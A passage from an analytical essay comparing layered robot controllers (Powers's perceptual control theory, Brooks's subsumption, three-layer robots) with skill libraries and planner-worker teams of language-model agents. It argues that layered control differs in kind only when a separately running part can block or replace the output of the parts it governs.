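Perceptual control theory, which the engineer William Powers set out in a 1973 book, makes an even stronger claim about the authority of higher levels. It holds that stacked feedback loops produce behaviour, and that each loop acts to keep something it senses at a reference value. Higher loops act only by setting the reference values of lower ones. In *The Nature of Robots*, Powers (1979) argues that the brain cannot command a muscle to contract and can only set the reference value for the tension sensed in its tendon, because every muscle used in voluntary movement belongs to a loop that controls that tension.

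In his worked example, the lowest loops have a gain of 10. Let $r$ be the reference, $p$ the sensed tension and $d$ an outside pull on the tendon. The muscle pulls with a force of $10(r-p)$, so the loop settles at

$$p=10(r-p)+d,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p=\frac{10r+d}{11}.$$

If the reference is 20 and nothing else pulls on the tendon, the muscle produces a tension of 18.2. If somebody pulls with a force of 5, the sensed tension rises only to 18.6, because the muscle relaxes and produces only 13.6. With an outside pull of 20, the muscle goes slack, even though the reference is still 20.

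The example joins three such muscles at one point. Three loops at a second level control the sideways force, the vertical force and the total tension. Each loop works through the same three muscles and adjusts them crudely, by adding its output to a muscle's reference, subtracting it or leaving it out. All three loops still reach their targets at the same time, because each keeps correcting until the value it senses matches its target.

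A third level could not bypass the second. Powers leaves the reason as a puzzle, but it follows from his numbers. If the third level added its own signal to a muscle's reference, the second-level loops would sense the change as a disturbance and, with a gain of 50, cancel about 98 per cent of it. In subsumption, by contrast, a new layer may attach a wire to any module below it.

This supports the first premise well, because the higher level keeps its authority whatever the lower loop is doing and also uses what the lower loop can do. But the third premise is again a problem, because if the top level fails and the reference falls to zero, the lower loop holds the tension near zero and the limb goes limp. Brooks's lower layers could keep avoiding obstacles because their goals were built in. The first and third premises are therefore hard to satisfy together, since the more a layer's goals come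 from above, the less it can do alone.

A fault in the lower loop can also make the higher one fail. Powers notes that a muscle may go into violent spasm if an anaesthetic blocks its sensory nerve, because the loop contracts the muscle harder and harder to produce a signal that never arrives. In his model the second level receives a copy of the same signal, so its input would be wrong too.

Young (2018), in *A perception-based approach to robotics and artificial life*, recommends this architecture for robots. A driver, for example, turns the wheel until the car looks centred between the white lines, and doesn't need to know whether wind or a soft tyre pushed it off course. Higher levels control more complex perceptions in the same way. The article is an opinion piece without experiments. One advantage it lists is that the same simple unit serves at every level, but this supports the view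 that layered control does not differ in kind from a collection of skills. If the units are the same, a governing layer differs from the layers below only in what it senses and what it connects to.

*Layered control architectures in robots and vertebrates* (Prescott, Redgrave and Gurney, 1999) describes parallels between subsumption and the layered control systems in vertebrate brains, so biological evidence doesn't favour set points over overrides either.

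### Modules without a boss

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) defines a hierarchy as any system whose parts have parts of their own, such as a book with chapters, sections and sentences. This definition doesn't require authority. Simon called the narrower kind, in which every group has a boss, a "formal hierarchy". He considered a diamond a very flat hierarchy because it has a huge number of atoms at a single level. By the same definition, a skill library is also a flat hierarchy, and sorting its skills into categories makes it less flat.

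Herbert Simon's idea of near-decomposability explains why hierarchy and modularity so often occur together. A system is nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly within each subsystem and only weakly between subsystems. Each subsystem behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run it depends on the others only through some overall quantity, such as an average.

Simon illustrates this with a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well, and the partitions that divide each room into cubicles insulate badly. Suppose there are two rooms with two cubicles each. The cubicles in the first room are at 30 and 20 degrees, and those behind them in the second room are at 10 and 0. If heat passes through the partitions at a rate of 1 per hour and through the wall at 0.01, the temperature differences after $t$ hours are

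$$10e^{-2t}\ \text{within each room}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 20e^{-0.02t}\ \text{between the rooms' averages}.$$

After three hours, the cubicles in each room differ by about 0.02 degrees, but the rooms still differ by 18.8 degrees. After five days, the rooms differ by 1.8 degrees. One thermometer per room is enough to describe temperatures throughout the building after the first few hours.

The building has a fast process and a slow one, but no room controls another. Separate time scales can therefore come from modularity alone, which weakens the second premise. A governing layer usually runs at its own speed, but a part can do that without governing anything.

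Layered controllers often fit the pattern well. *Hierarchical Control* describes each layer as treating the layers below it as a "virtual body", which hides their details and gives the layer a simpler view of the world. A skill library fits the pattern less well because it is more modular in storage than in use. Its skills sit in separate folders, but the model reads all their descriptions together, and Song and Wei found that adding skills changed which ones an agent opened.

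Simon also explained why stable parts help when something goes wrong. Two watchmakers build watches with 1,000 parts, and the telephone interrupts each of them about once in every hundred parts. One has to start the whole watch again after each call. The other builds stable subassemblies of ten and loses only the one in progress. Simon calculated that the second watchmaker would be about 4,000 times as fast, but a reading guide from MIT notes that the calculation is wrong by a factor of two. Completing $n$ parts in a row without an interruption takes an average of

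$$\frac{0.99^{-n}-1}{0.01}$$

attempts to add a part. That is about 2.3 million for the whole watch, compared with about 1,170 for all 111 subassemblies together, so the true ratio is close to 2,000.

According to the guide from MIT, hierarchy has at least two distinct uses, stability and delegation. The watch has stability without delegation, since no subassembly directs the others. The factory tree has delegation, but its lower modules can't do much without the top. The argument for a difference in kind treats stability and delegation as inseparable, but a design can have either one without the other.

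### Rewriting a hierarchy as one selector

The case for a difference of degree starts from the fact that an engineer can often rewrite a layered controller as one selector with memory. The engineer puts every layer's stored state into a single memory, $m=(s_1,\dots,s_n)$, and writes one program that reads the current situation $x$, chooses the action and updates the memory:

$$a=G(m,x),\qquad m'=F(m,x).$$

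The program runs at the speed of the fastest layer and uses a counter to time updates to the parts of memory that belonged to slower layers. If it runs fast enough, the robot behaves exactly as it did before. Adding a variable to a behaviour tree so that it can reproduce a state machine uses the same technique.

The rewritten controller can be much harder to understand. The bottom layer of Brooks's robot Allen has six modules with at most sixteen states each, so describing them separately takes at most 96 states. A single machine may need one state for every combination, up to $16^6$, or about 16.8 million, before counting the modules' variables. Someone who believes in a difference of degree can accept this and say that layers are a very good way to write a controller, but that nobody could detect them by watching the robot.

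Each design also contains the other. Gat describes the bottom layer of a three-layer robot as a library of behaviours, with an external input determining which are active. A router that picks skills for a language-model agent does a similar job, so a library with a router is already a shallow hierarchy. Li writes out the procedures for a team and for a single agent with skills, and they differ mainly in one line, which chooses the next agent in the team's procedure and the next skill in the single agent's.

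Ranking does not require a central controller either. Brooks concluded in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* that a mobile robot does not need one, and he described his controller as a set of agents, each busy in its own "solipsist world". The wiring between those agents still determined which ones could override others.

### What the merging conditions imply

Such rewriting should work for a team of language-model agents that meets Li's conditions for merging it into one agent: exchanges that fit into a sequence, a shared history and the same model throughout. Pipelines and routers with workers qualify. The formal condition requires an ordering in which no agent comes both before and after another, so a writer who revises in response to a critic qualifies only on a generous reading that counts each round as a new step.

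Li counts the merged agent as equivalent if it gives every possible output $y$ with the same probability as the team, for every task $x$:

$$P_{\text{team}}(y\mid x)=P_{\text{merged}}(y\mid x).$$

This is a demanding standard. The experiments compared average accuracy, which can match even if the outputs differ. A critic in a team follows its own role description, whereas a merged agent receives both the writer's and the critic's instructions. The merged agent may therefore behave differently in practice, since extra text can change what a model does.

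The managers that these conditions allow engineers to remove run the same model as their workers, base their decisions on the same history and wait for their turn. They have authority but no independent grounds for using it. The safety controller in a Simplex design is very different, because it uses another program and the decision module can hand it control while the complex controller is still running. Merging is therefore easiest where the governing part was least independent.

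### Equal behaviour until something breaks

Two controllers can behave identically when every part works and differently when one fails. The equivalence equation compares a working team with a working agent, so it doesn't cover what happens if the critic stops responding. The merged agent has no separate critic that could stop responding while the writer keeps working.

Suppose a car must brake if the road is blocked and otherwise follow its planner. One engineer writes a single program that checks the road, calls the planner, sends the command to the wheels and starts again. Another puts the road check on its own processor with its own connection to the brakes. The two cars drive identically as long as the planner returns commands in time. If the planner hangs, the second car can still brake, but the first keeps carrying out its last command because its program never reaches the next road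 check.

An architecture diagram may not show which of these an engineer has built. On Alfred, the robot from the 1993 contest, the controller and its safety routine ran on one computer, while the sequencer and deliberator ran on a laptop connected by a serial cable. If the laptop had crashed, the safety routine could still have stopped the robot in front of an obstacle. The sequencer and deliberator were less protected from each other. According to Gat, the laptop's version of the programming language Lisp could run only one thread at a time, so an endless search in the deliberator could have blocked the sequencer. He says the layers run as separate processes, but also that a programmer can carefully interleave them in a single process.

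Allen's layers were less independent in practice than in its wiring diagram. Brooks designed each module as a separate small processor, but *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* explains that he simulated them all on a single Lisp machine, so a crash of that machine would have stopped every layer. He argues from the design that lower layers keep working when a higher one fails, but he reports no test in which he made a higher layer fail.

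Running a reviewer as a separate process helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the worker. Suppose a worker is wrong in 10 per cent of tasks and a reviewer misses 10 per cent of wrong answers. If the reviewer's misses are unrelated to the cause of the error, 1 per cent of tasks end with an undetected mistake. But if half of the worker's errors come from a misleading document that the reviewer also believes, the figure is

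$$5\%+(5\%\times0.1)=5.5\%.$$

Two copies of one model that read the same history may well share errors like this. Merging them would then lose little, because the second copy would rarely catch the first one's errors.

### Three questions for four designs

If layered control differed in kind from a collection of skills, the ranked designs should respond alike to failures and changes, and the skill library should respond differently. The table compares Brooks's robot, a three-layer robot, a skill library and a team like Cursor's, in which planners assign tasks to workers. Its answers are inferences from how each design works, not results of experiments that disabled parts of it.

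| Design | If the top fails | If an engineer adds a part | If a part disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks's robot | Suppression expires, and the robot wanders and avoids obstacles | Old modules stay unchanged, but the new layer may override any of them | The higher layer wins wherever a wire gives it priority |
| Three-layer robot | Without its planner, the robot can still do tasks that need no search | A new behaviour does nothing until the sequencer selects it | A behaviour can report failure so that the sequencer chooses again, and a safety routine can stop the robot |
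| Skill library | Without the model, nothing runs | The new description may change which skills the agent opens for other tasks | The model resolves the conflict, perhaps differently each time |
| Planner and workers | Workers finish their current tasks and then have nothing to do | A new worker can take on tasks, but the planner has more reports to read | A worker can report its concerns, or depart from the plan |

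When the top fails, the planner's team halts much as the skill library does, though later. Only the team is a hierarchy, so responses to this failure don't divide neatly between hierarchical and flat systems. Brooks's robot handles the failure better than either, but only if its top layer stops completely instead of sending bad headings.

The three-layer robot is the best protected from disruption when an engineer adds a part, because the new behaviour stays idle until someone changes the sequencer's program. Brooks's robot and the skill library are both more exposed, even though only Brooks's robot has fixed ranks. When parts conflict, a suppressing wire or a safety routine in the robots overrides the other part directly, whereas a written instruction in the language-model designs works only if the model follows it.

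Layered control therefore differs in kind from a collection of skills only when one part runs separately from the parts it governs and can block or replace their output without their help. Ranking the parts, or giving them separate memories or speeds, makes a difference of degree. Turning the separate part into one more skill would remove a protection, though the loss might go unnoticed until a fault occurs.

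The part with this power doesn't have to be at the top. On Alfred it was a short safety routine in the lowest layer, and in Simplex it is the simpler of the two controllers. A router that only picks a skill doesn't have this power, and neither does a planner that only assigns tasks. A skill library can gain it without a planner if the harness checks every tool call, because the check applies whichever skill the agent has opened. The library then satisfies the first premise but not the third, because no useful work continues once the model stops.
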